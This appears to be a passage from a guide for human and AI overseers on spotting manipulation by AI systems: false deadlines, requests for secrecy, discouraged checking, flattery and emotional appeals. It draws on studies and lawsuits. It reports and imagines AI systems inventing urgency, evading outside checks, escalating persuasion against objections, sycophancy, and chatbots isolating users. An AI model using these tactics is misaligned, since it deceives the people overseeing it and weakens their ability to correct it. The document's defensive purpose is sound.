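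By this test, 157 of the 393 timers were deceptive, or 40%. One fashion retailer's offer stayed open after its 60-minute timer expired. A shopper in 2019 who assumed that every timer was false would have been wrong about most of them, as far as the test could tell. The test covered only five days, so it could not catch a false deadline further away than that. A timer also passed if the shop ended the offer on time, even if the shop had chosen the date itself and could have chosen a later one.

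Those figures are now seven years old. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reported fake countdown timers on 42 of 399 online shops, but did not report how many shops had genuine ones. The Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) found that 18% of 314 traders checked during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales used pressure selling, such as countdown timers or claims that a product was running out, and that more than half of these cases were misleading. This newer figure includes false scarcity as well as false deadlines and comes from a period of heavy discounting, so it does not show that a larger share of timers are fake than in 2019. The 2019 and 2026 figures both suggest that urgency in online shops is false roughly half the time, with a wide margin of error.

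A deadline alone is therefore a weak sign of manipulation for an overseer. The shop figures also come from a trade in which sellers profit from rushing buyers and have often invented the urgency. Among AI systems that rarely manipulate, a larger share of deadlines should be genuine.

Regulators have also had to look beyond the timers. In October 2026 the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, fined the furniture retailer Wayfair £4.8 million over one-day deals after which many of the products stayed on sale at the same price or less. Wong (2026) reports in *3 retailers caught using misleading website features* that a Singapore mattress shop's one-week "Flash Sale" in January became a Valentine's Day sale in February and continued under new names for nearly two years. The shop's checkout timers also had no effect on whether customers could buy anything. A customer who visited once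 could not have noticed either deception.

British law now treats such deadlines as automatically unfair. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026) explains that the rule covers false time limits meant to make people decide immediately and deny them the time to make an informed choice. Mondaq's *UK Consumer Law Revolution* reports that a court order against another mattress company, Emma Sleep, requires each timer to make clear what happens when it runs out, and the promotion to end with it. The company also may not use a timer if it will run much the same promotion again within 28 days, or 21 days for Black Friday sales.

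An overseer can apply the same test to an AI system's past deadlines. If the system has declared twelve deadlines this year, the overseer can look up what happened after each one. If most passed without consequence, the overseer has a reason to discount the next one. This record is more useful than the shop figures because it concerns the system making the request.

### AI systems as overseers

If the overseer is an AI, a deadline may not rush it the way it would rush a person. Telling a language model that it has one hour does not make it read sixty pages any faster or give it less time to answer. But the stated deadline could still persuade the model that skipping a check is acceptable.

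In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested how 30 language models respond to this sort of pressure. They wrote 108 workplace requests that were clearly wrong, such as deleting documents needed in a lawsuit, and gave the models tools to carry them out. They presented each request in five languages, either alone or with one extra sentence of social pressure. To create urgency, they typically added that the deadline was an hour away and left no time for the normal process. The models also received either "ethical" background instructions, which told them to evaluate requests carefully and refuse harmful ones, or "neutral" instructions, which left this out. Another language model judged whether each response carried out the harmful action.

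| Added sentence | Harmful actions, ethical instructions | Harmful actions, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35% | 12.27% |
| Others already do this | 1.74% | 10.68% |
| Urgency | 2.49% | 14.03% |
| A superior has asked for it | 3.04% | 14.76% |
| It slightly extends something already approved | 3.14% | 15.02% |
| Someone has already approved it | 3.79% | 15.10% |

Urgency made little difference. With ethical instructions, it raised the rate of harmful actions by 0.14 percentage points, or about 23 actions in 16,200 trials. With neutral instructions, it raised the rate by 1.76 points. The main statistical analysis compares each kind of pressure with authority, so it does not directly test whether the difference between urgency and no pressure could be chance. In the example sentence for authority, the superior also wants the task done urgently, so the two kinds of pressure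 overlap. A claim that someone had already approved the request had a larger effect than urgency. The background instructions mattered far more than either, which suggests that whoever deploys an AI overseer can do more by telling it to evaluate requests carefully than by shielding it from urgent language.

The averages also don't show how much the models differed. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions under any condition, while Qwen3-14B took them in 46% of trials. The experiment tested whether models would obey plainly wrong requests, but an overseer more often faces a request that would be right if the facts were as described. A model that refuses to destroy evidence might still accept a false deadline for stopping a release.

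Developers could instead tell an AI overseer to avoid anything urgent. *DECEPTICON* (2025), which studies how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, includes a defensive instruction like this. It warns the agent about countdown timers and vague limited-time offers, and tells it to pick an item that has neither. This is reasonable for a shopping agent with many similar products to choose from, even if it unfairly penalizes shops whose timers are real. But the overseer in the release case has only one set of patient records to decide about, so it can't switch to an alternative.

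### Four questions about a deadline

An overseer who cannot follow a sixty-page proof can usually still investigate its deadline, which tends to be a much simpler claim. These four questions are a practical inference from the evidence on hurried judgment and false timers, not a tested protocol:

1. What event outside the conversation sets the deadline?
2. Can the overseer confirm that event without relying on the system?
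3. If the system is right, what will be lost by waiting one hour, or one day?
4. Can a reversible step prevent that loss in the meantime?

The answer to the first question should be an event with a specific time. "Patients could be harmed" is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't explain why the decision must come by three o'clock. The overseer should also ask when the system first learned of the problem. A system that found the weakness in the morning and reported it at two has manufactured the urgency, even though the three o'clock release is real. Its activity logs may show the delay.

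The overseer has to choose the source used to check a deadline, because a link or contact that the system supplies may only repeat the system's own claim. If the system can edit the release calendar, the calendar is not independent evidence either, and the overseer should call the person who runs the releases.

The third question covers both an hour and a day because losses build up in different ways. If the agency publishes the records at three, nearly all the harm happens at once, so deciding at ten past three is little better than deciding the next morning. If someone is already downloading the records, each hour of delay may expose more patients. With many commercial deadlines, the most a customer can lose is a discount.

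If there is an easy, reversible step, the overseer can take it first and answer the other questions afterwards without a deadline. The step should have an end date. Otherwise, a system could raise a new alarm every day to make a short delay permanent and keep the records from outside researchers. Some genuine emergencies offer no such step, and then waiting does real harm.

Suppose first that the deadline in the release case is real. The system says that the agency will publish the records at three, and the overseer phones the publications office to confirm this. If the weakness exists, waiting an hour may make patients' names public for good. But the office can postpone the release by a day, which would annoy some researchers. The overseer asks it to do so and sends the data to the statistician. The call confirmed only the deadline, and the statistician now has a day to check whether the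 weakness exists. The overseer has not had to accept the system's proof or decide whether to cancel the release altogether.

Suppose that the release is not due until Monday. The system still says at two o'clock that the overseer must cancel by three, because the publishing software will then lock the files and nobody will be able to withdraw them. This claim names an outside event, so it passes the first question. The overseer calls the software's administrator, who says that staff can withdraw files at any time before publication. Waiting a day therefore loses nothing, and no protective step is necessary yet. The false deadline does not prove that the system meant to mislead anyone, since it may have relied on an out-of-date manual. It also does not show that the patient data are safe, so the overseer should still send them to the statistician, who has until Monday to test them. The overseer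 should also ask the system where it got the three o'clock limit.

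## Recognising isolation and discouraged checking

Extra time helps an overseer only if someone uses it to test the claim. In the message about the patient records, the system also asked the overseer to say nothing to the colleague who usually reviews releases, and advised against going through the proof. An overseer who followed both requests could postpone the release for a week and still know only what the system had said. Such requests remove different safeguards, so they should not all be called isolation, and honest speakers have good reasons for some of them.

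### Five ways to prevent a check

The table separates five behaviors, using invented messages from the release case. Each manipulative message has an honest one beside it that resembles it.

| Behavior | Manipulative message | Honest message |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for secrecy | "Keep this between us. Nobody else at the agency needs to know." | "Please don't tell the reviewer yet, because the report concerns him. The security office should see it today." |
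| Discrediting other sources | "The statisticians always protect management. Ignore whatever they tell you." | "The statisticians' last audit used an older file, so it doesn't cover this weakness. The log shows the dates." |
| Making the listener doubt their own judgment | "You've misread figures like these before. It's safer to let me decide." | "That column counts visits, not patients, so your total is too high. The heading is on page two." |
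| Claiming that a check is unnecessary or impossible | "I've already verified this, and nobody could repeat the analysis in time anyway." | "Nobody can check the whole proof by three, but a statistician could try the method on one record in ten minutes." |
| Answering a check with more persuasion | "You're right to be careful. Here are five more analyses that confirm the risk." | "Here is one record, the public register it matches and the steps in between. You can repeat them without me." |

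Secrecy limits who hears about the claim, whereas discrediting other sources leaves the overseer free to ask anyone but less likely to believe the answers. An overseer who has already read the system's claim that the statisticians protect management may take the statisticians' assurance that the data are sound as further proof of a cover-up. Honest criticism of a source usually concerns a specific error that the listener can check.

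Honest corrections also lower a listener's confidence, but they show the listener a specific mistake and so leave them better able to judge. A remark about the listener's general incompetence does not help them judge, even if it is true. The overseer may well be a worse statistician than the system, but that is a reason to consult another statistician rather than let the system decide.

The claim that a check is impossible is often partly true, since nobody can work through sixty pages of statistics in an hour. The overseer can also ask a statistician whether the claim is true. An honest system has a reason to look for a smaller check that fits into the hour, because it expects to pass.

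A system can answer a check with more persuasion only after the overseer has objected, so a transcript without objections can't show whether it does so. This behaviour is also easy to mistake for cooperation. The overseer asked for the name of one patient and received five analyses, which look generous even though none of them names a patient.

### The consultants who questioned GPT-4

Researchers at MIT, Harvard and Warwick observed this last behavior among management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in a study reported in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* and described by Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Using GPT-4, 72 consultants analyzed a fictitious company's clothing brands from financial data and interview notes, then recommended one for investment. The researchers chose this problem because GPT-4 could not reliably solve it. They logged all 4,339 prompts and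 examined what happened when a consultant checked a fact, pointed out an inconsistency or disagreed.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. The most likely explanation is that 244 took part in a wider project and 72 of them tried to validate the model's output, which is how Walsh describes the 72. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, counts 132 attempts to validate and writes that GPT-4 escalated in response to every one.

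The researchers sorted GPT-4's tactics, 14 in all, into the three appeals of classical rhetoric. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologizing for an error while presenting it as minor, conspicuously displaying calculations, and shifting the blame. When one consultant objected, for example, GPT-4 replied that the consultant had apparently not provided any financial data. Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons, precise-looking figures and reframings that supported the original analysis. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant's remarks, imitating the consultant's language and frequently using "we".

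Walsh also describes how GPT-4's responses escalated. It first added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. After still more questions, it combined all three kinds of appeal. At most 30 of the 72 consultants can have made the three or more challenges needed to reach that last stage, assuming that the count of 132 attempts is right, each attempt was a single challenge and every consultant made at least one.

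MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* singles out the volume of unrequested data, which could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own expert judgment. Other experiments, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), make this plausible. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* reports converging evidence that AI is more persuasive than skilled humans because it supplies more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and human-length messages. An overseer could impose a similar limit by asking for a three-sentence reply that addresses only the objection.

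The consultants study is weaker evidence about how to recognize a false case. A model with the right answer should also defend it, and would probably show its calculations and cite figures, which the coding scheme counts as persuasive tactics. To find out how well escalation distinguishes false cases from true ones, the researchers would need to compare how often GPT-4 escalated in these conversations and in similar ones where it had been right. Walsh also gives no figure for how many consultants gave in. The researchers attribute GPT-4's behavior to a design that favors adoption and "stickiness", but the replies alone cannot establish why GPT-4 wrote them.

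The education writer Downes raises three other objections: the model dates from 2023, the business problem may not have a correct answer, and a model asked to validate its answer will naturally defend it, as a student might before a professor. The first is fair and limits what the study shows about current systems. On the second, an earlier experiment with the firm's consultants used a business case of this type with a set correct answer, and human graders and GPT-4 agreed on more than 95% of the responses. This shows that the marking was consistent, but the set answer may not have been the only reasonable one. The third is the strongest objection to calling the replies manipulative. It matters less to an overseer, who learns little from a defense the model would give whether or not its answer was right.

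Newer models sometimes correct their mistakes when they review them. Inc. Russia reports on a University of Arizona study in which seven models reviewed answers where they had endorsed a false statement. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, corrected every error, while ChatGPT 3.5 corrected only 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four errors. Many of the statements were simple falsehoods, such as that cheese is green, so withdrawing them was easier than rethinking an investment recommendation.

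The same study found models with the opposite fault. When the researchers argued for the false statements, moving from polite disagreement to insults, DeepSeek-R1's rate of agreement rose from 1% to 22.2%, although some of its replies may have been sarcastic. ChatGPT 3.5's rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%. So whether a model backs down depends a good deal on the model and on how the person argues. An overseer who only challenges a system and watches whether it gives way has not tested whether its claim is true.

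Questioning the system at length may also make the overseer a less independent judge. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, a programming agent, to evaluate an advisory program for farmers. They made four methodological choices, each between two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which option the agent would argue for. The agents were not allowed to distort the data and had to abandon their position if the evidence went against it.

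Analysts who already had a preference changed it 60% of the time when their agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. 77% of the analysts used their agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% openly said so. The agents changed these experts' preferences without asking for secrecy or discouraging checks. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' positions, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work.

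The agents had less influence on the final decision about whether to expand the program. When the agent favored expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. According to the researchers, the influence was weaker because the analysts by then had a calculated result to compare with a fixed threshold. An overseer could similarly decide what would count as proof before reading the system's case, for example by requiring that someone outside the conversation be able to name one patient.

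Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, similarly recommend that companies validate an answer in a different session from the one that produced it, using another model, another reviewer or a set of prepared tests. They also list warning signs that may follow an objection: rising confidence, longer replies, reassurance and repeated returns to the same conclusion. Because a good answer to a hard question may also be long and confident, the overseer should judge a reply by whether it deals with the particular objection in a form that someone else could test.

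Skills4Good AI illustrates this with a fictional lawyer who doubts that a court decision supports her argument. She asks the AI tool to look again, and it replies with three more authorities and a commentary. She finds the error only by reading the decision, which applies to consumer contracts, not commercial ones like hers.

### Chatbots and the people around their users

Recent lawsuits allege that chatbots isolated users in private life by coming between them and the people who might have helped them. In July 2026 the family of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old accountant in Alabama who died by suicide in June 2025, sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Believed It Kept Woman's Soul Before Tragic Death, Lawsuit Claims*, the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT isolated her over several months, convinced her that she was a religious prophet, and presented itself as her friend,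 then her love and eventually her God. OpenAI disputes the allegations and is defending the suit, as IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die* reports.

*You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) takes its title from a message ChatGPT allegedly sent to Madison. If ChatGPT did write this, it would have raised her confidence in her own judgment and dismissed in advance anyone who might have told her that she was unwell. A speaker can cut someone off from advice by persuading them that they are too incompetent to disagree, or that they see too clearly to need anyone else.

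Other allegations in the suits match other behaviors in the table. In Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly convinced him that she was spying on him and planning to poison him, which would be an extreme case of discrediting another person. The parents of Bowen Wan, a former Amazon engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan for coming off her medication. When her seizures became more frequent, they say, it repeatedly reassured her that the plan was working. Worsening seizures are a reason to see a doctor, and such reassurance makes that check seem unnecessary. RadarOnline's *Full Story of How ChatGPT Is Facing Lawsuits Over Its Alleged Role* (2026), a tabloid account, quotes OpenAI as calling her death "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and reports its statement that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

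A user can also become isolated without the chatbot asking for it. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, had spent months confiding in a ChatGPT persona that acted as her therapist. RadarOnline writes that her parents and her real therapist reportedly did not know about the conversations. This does not show that ChatGPT asked her to hide them, and people often keep such things private. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said it had strengthened its safeguards with help from mental health experts.

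Other lawsuits mainly concern dependence and product design. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, reports on Austin Gordon, who died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Reliance can lead to isolation, but someone may rely heavily on a chatbot that keeps urging them to call a friend.

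None of these reports describes a court finding about what ChatGPT wrote or whether it caused a death. The families' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a few lines from thousands may give a misleading picture. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, OpenAI disputes parts of his family's account but has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That weakness matters because isolation may build up over months while each message looks harmless. A reviewer who sees only one day's messages could easily miss it.

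Lawsuits also cannot show how common the behavior is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for analyzing conversations, to rate real exchanges for their potential to disempower the user. One category, reality distortion potential, covered conversations that could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. It was the most common severe problem, but it occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

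These ratings measure potential harm and cover much more than isolation. The researchers also found some evidence of actual harm, including users who acted on conspiracy theories the AI had endorsed. Problems were concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness, where friends, relatives and doctors would otherwise be the obvious people to ask. In what the researchers call authority projection, users put the AI in charge and asked it to command or discipline them. These users have already stopped looking for outside advice, so the AI does not have to discourage it.

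### Which secrets are legitimate

Many honest requests for secrecy have a clear purpose. Someone who reports a colleague for fraud may ask the listener not to tell that colleague, who could destroy evidence or retaliate. A security researcher may keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, because attackers could use the details. A doctor may discuss a difficult case with a specialist without naming the patient.

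In each example, the reason for secrecy also sets its limits. An investigator can be told about the accusation even though the accused colleague can't. The flaw is kept from the public and attackers until it is fixed, but the engineers who have to fix it can know. The overseer can therefore ask who must not know, what would go wrong if they found out, and when they can be told. A frightened person may say "tell nobody" at first but still give sensible answers when asked.

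The system's reason for leaving out the reviewer is that he may have planted the weakness. The overseer can respect the request for a day without believing this, because someone else can test the data in the meantime. But the accusation applies only to the reviewer, so it gives no reason to keep the claim from a statistician in another department or from the overseer's manager. The secrecy also has to end at some point, because the agency should hear the reviewer's side before it acts against him.

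### Does the speaker accept some outside check?

A request to avoid one particular person is weak evidence of whether a claim is true, because an honest speaker and a manipulator may both have good reason to distrust that person. But an honest speaker who expects the claim to hold up needs to exclude only the people the reason applies to, while a speaker whose claim would fail must exclude everyone who could expose it. The overseer can tell these cases apart by granting the objection, proposing someone else, and seeing whether the speaker will accept any competent outside check.

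Suppose the overseer agrees to leave out the reviewer and proposes the statistician instead. An honest system would have no reason to refuse, though it might ask the overseer to hand over the files in person so that the method does not spread by email. A manipulative system might answer that the statistician is a friend of the reviewer. If the overseer then suggests the manager, the system might say that she wants to protect the department's reputation, and that an outside auditor would take too long. Any one of these objections could be true, but together they imply that no competent person can be trusted or reached, which is much harder to believe than that one colleague is dishonest.

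Some invented numbers show how the test improves on secrecy alone. Suppose an overseer receives 100 manipulative messages and 100 honest ones, and 50 of the manipulative and 25 of the honest messages ask to leave somebody out. The overseer responds to each of these 75 requests by proposing another competent checker.

| | Manipulative | Honest | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to leave somebody out | 50 | 25 | 2 |
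| Then refuses every other check | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Then accepts another check | 20 | 24 | 0.83 |

Refusing every check is strong evidence of manipulation here. The overseer still has to carry out any check the system accepts, because acceptance is barely evidence of honesty. Sincerely mistaken systems and manipulators that expect to pass may accept too.

The system's agreement to a check also has to be real. The overseer should choose the checker, since a system could recommend someone who is easy to fool. Another copy of the same system is a poor choice because it may share the first one's mistakes or aims. The checker needs the skill to find the fault and access to the original data, not only to the system's summary. The overseer must not take any irreversible step before the result arrives. A system has not really accepted a check if it agrees to the statistician but sends only selected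 files, or urges the overseer to cancel the whole project in the meantime.

Honest speakers will sometimes fail the test. Every expert in a small field may work for the accused organization, or the law may forbid showing the material to anyone without a clearance. The overseer can then look for a narrower check, such as showing an outsider one anonymous record, or postpone the check and take only reversible steps until then. A speaker facing a genuine obstacle can usually help find a way around it.

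The overseer does not need the system's permission for any of this. Proposing a checker shows how the system reacts, but it also warns a manipulative system that a check is coming. If the system can edit the patient records, then before mentioning the statistician, the overseer should have someone save a copy that the system cannot change.

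## Separating flattery and bias exploitation from honest appeals

An AI system can give the overseer plenty of time, accept any check the overseer proposes, and still influence the decision through feelings unrelated to the evidence. It can do this through flattery or by appealing to guilt, fear, conformity or scarcity. These appeals are hard to judge because honest advisers also praise good work, warn of real dangers and mention what other experts think.

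### What each appeal works on

Flattery uses people's wish to think well of themselves. Anyone who doubts the flatterer's judgment has to doubt the compliment too. Praise can also make one choice seem more in character than another. For example, an overseer the system has just called independent-minded may feel that consulting a colleague would look timid.

Guilt makes people want to make up for harm they have caused. A manipulator exploits this by blaming the listener for harm that is imaginary or somebody else's fault. If the system writes, "After all my work on this, you're going to ask someone else?", an ordinary check starts to feel hurtful, though it harms nobody.

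An appeal to fear relies on people's wish to avoid harm and their tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. A vivid account of one patient losing a job after a leak may frighten the overseer just as much whether the chance of a leak is one in ten or one in a million.

People conform because other people's choices often carry information and because most people dislike standing apart from a group. A system can exploit both tendencies by inventing a majority ("every other department has approved this") or by counting people who merely copied one another as independent supporters.

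Scarcity appeals use people's tendency to value something more when they may lose the chance to have it. They overlap with urgency, but the limit can be on supply rather than time. "The agency allows one exception a quarter, and nobody has used it yet" makes the exception attractive without showing that this dataset deserves it.

AI overseers can be susceptible too. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models try to persuade one another of false facts, such as that a writer who had worked in Munich had worked in Paris. Their eleven strategies included flattery, conformity and scarcity. Scarcity raised the success rate with a small Llama model by 15% over a plain request, but no strategy worked best in every case. In the workplace tests by Bonás and colleagues, newer models took harmful actions slightly less often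 when told that others already did something. An overseer can't assume an appeal that works on one model will work on another.

### Experiments with sycophantic AI

In AI research, sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users without good reason. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of cases.

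The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after endorsement than after criticism.

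| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People who discussed a real conflict with the endorsing chatbot also trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to return to it.

The comparison group heard criticism, so these differences combine the effect of being endorsed with the effect of not being challenged. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version that neither agreed nor disagreed. Among 391 people who asked for personal advice, those with the sycophantic AI rated it higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (Cohen's d = 0.39). Cohen's d is the difference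 between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the absence of criticism.

An AI that disagrees can lose trust even when it is more reliable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of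 the four versions, they rated the objective version's trustworthiness at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. People's average change in confidence did not differ significantly between versions. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement.

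Sycophancy has had clearer effects on confidence in some other experiments. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's views more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward.

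### Why agreement can add no evidence

Batista and Griffiths also explain how a perfectly rational person could become overconfident in this way. Suppose someone has some initial evidence, d₀, and tells an AI which hypothesis they favor. The AI replies with a new example, d₁, chosen to fit that hypothesis. The person believes that the example is a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule:

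p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

Here h is any one hypothesis, and the sum runs over all of them. If people state each hypothesis with the probability that their initial evidence gives it, the chance that the AI produces a given example equals the denominator. The two therefore cancel when we average over all possible examples, leaving p(h | d₀), the belief that people started with. As a group, these people get no closer to the truth, but each of them keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and becomes surer of it.

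Suppose an overseer is 50% sure that a dataset is safe, and believes the system agrees with 90% of correct opinions and 30% of wrong ones. If the system agrees that the dataset is safe, the overseer should become 75% sure, and a second, independent agreement would raise this to 90%. But if the system agrees with whatever the overseer says, neither agreement is evidence, and the overseer should still be only 50% sure.

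To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and then received more examples from an AI. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers rising by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. When an ordinary chatbot chose the examples, 5.9% of people found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the examples were randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found it and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in the random group dropped out before the final rating, which makes the confidence gap less certain.

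The choice of examples may have mattered more than the praise. When the researchers told the AI to praise people enthusiastically, without telling it which examples to use, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. An overseer who ignores every compliment could still be misled by a system that reports only the test results that support what the overseer already believes.

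Sycophantic advice does not always entrench people's views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and favored considerations that supported their initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved them away from those leanings, possibly because even slanted advice contains some points the person had not considered.

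The evidence that flattery makes people like and trust an adviser is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes their conclusions. But trust alone could lead an overseer to skip a check. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an AI and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). The effect is modest, but an overseer who felt the same way might not call the statistician.

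### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Guilt and the fear of missing out have measurably affected users of AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers coded the replies.

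Five of the apps used emotional manipulation in 37.4% of their replies on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or hinted at something the user would miss.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered each goodbye with one of six replies, and the person could then leave or stay.

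| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages sent | Average further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| It is still waiting for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The guilt-laden plea kept people longer than a friendly goodbye, but their reported guilt did not explain why. They had no history with the chatbot, and guilt usually depends on a closer relationship, so an overseer who has worked with a system for months might react differently. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain why people answered the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain either effect. In a sample of people who kept writing,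 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

The "one more thing" reply also provoked little resentment. In a further experiment with 1,137 people, it made them no more inclined to stop using the app than a neutral reply did, whereas the plea raised that inclination from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. Whether the reply is manipulative depends on whether the speaker has something worth hearing. A friend who remembers something important at the door also says "one more thing", and the listener stays. The experiment measured how long people stayed in a chat, and staying is a much smaller concession than approving a release.

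### Two tests for an appeal

Under the accuracy test, an honest appeal must be accurate and relevant to the decision. This resembles Anthropic's rule for Claude's emotional appeals. "You found the duplicate records in March, so please look for the same fault here" cites something the overseer did and gives a reason to ask this overseer. "You found the duplicate records in March, so nobody needs to review your decision" starts from the same fact, but the conclusion does not follow.

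Fear is appropriate if the danger is about as likely and serious as the system makes it sound. If the system warns that patients could be identified, the overseer can ask how many and how. A majority view is relevant evidence if its members judged separately. Three statisticians who each tested the data provide much better evidence than three who read the system's summary and agreed with it. Guilt is appropriate if the overseer caused the harm and the proposed action would help repair it. Scarcity can also matter, for instance if only two people have clearance to see a file and the agency has to decide which of them should check it.

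The removal test takes the appeal out of the message and asks whether the remaining reasons still support the conclusion. Suppose the system sends the overseer this message about a dataset that normally needs two signatures:

> You think for yourself, while others here just follow the checklist. That's why I'm asking you to waive the second signature today. The second reviewer is on leave until Thursday. The file differs from last week's approved version only in two corrected dates, and the researchers have been waiting since Monday.

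The message fails the accuracy test because its praise is irrelevant to the decision, even if it is accurate. The agency requires two signatures so that no release depends on one person's judgment, however good. The overseer could check the praise by looking for past decisions in which they questioned a procedure for good reason, though few people judge their own independence impartially. The message also presents following the rule as a lack of character, which makes refusing unattractive without giving a reason not to refuse.

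For the removal test, the overseer crosses out the first sentence and the words "That's why". That leaves a request for a waiver and three reasons, which make a weak case. The reviewer's absence is a reason to find another reviewer or wait until Thursday. The delay is a drawback for the researchers, but the message contains no claim that two more days would harm anyone. The small size of the change is the strongest reason, because someone can compare the two files in minutes, but it supports a quick second review better than no review.

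The overseer could grant the waiver despite the flattery if the agency's rules allowed a single signature for minor corrections and a comparison of the files showed no changes except the two new dates. The remaining reasons would then be enough to justify it. The system would still have used an irrelevant appeal, and the overseer should record that in case it becomes a pattern.

### What removal can miss

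Some appeals contain the main reason for acting. If the system warns that a release will expose patients' names, deleting the whole warning would remove the case for stopping the release. The overseer should instead replace the frightening description with a plain statement of the danger, such as "anyone with the public register could identify about 40 patients", and then check the number.

Crossing out the compliment does not undo its effect on an overseer who has already read it. A colleague who has not seen the original can read the shortened version and say what they would decide. The colleague should also look for reasons that depend on the deleted praise without mentioning it, such as "this is a matter for your discretion".

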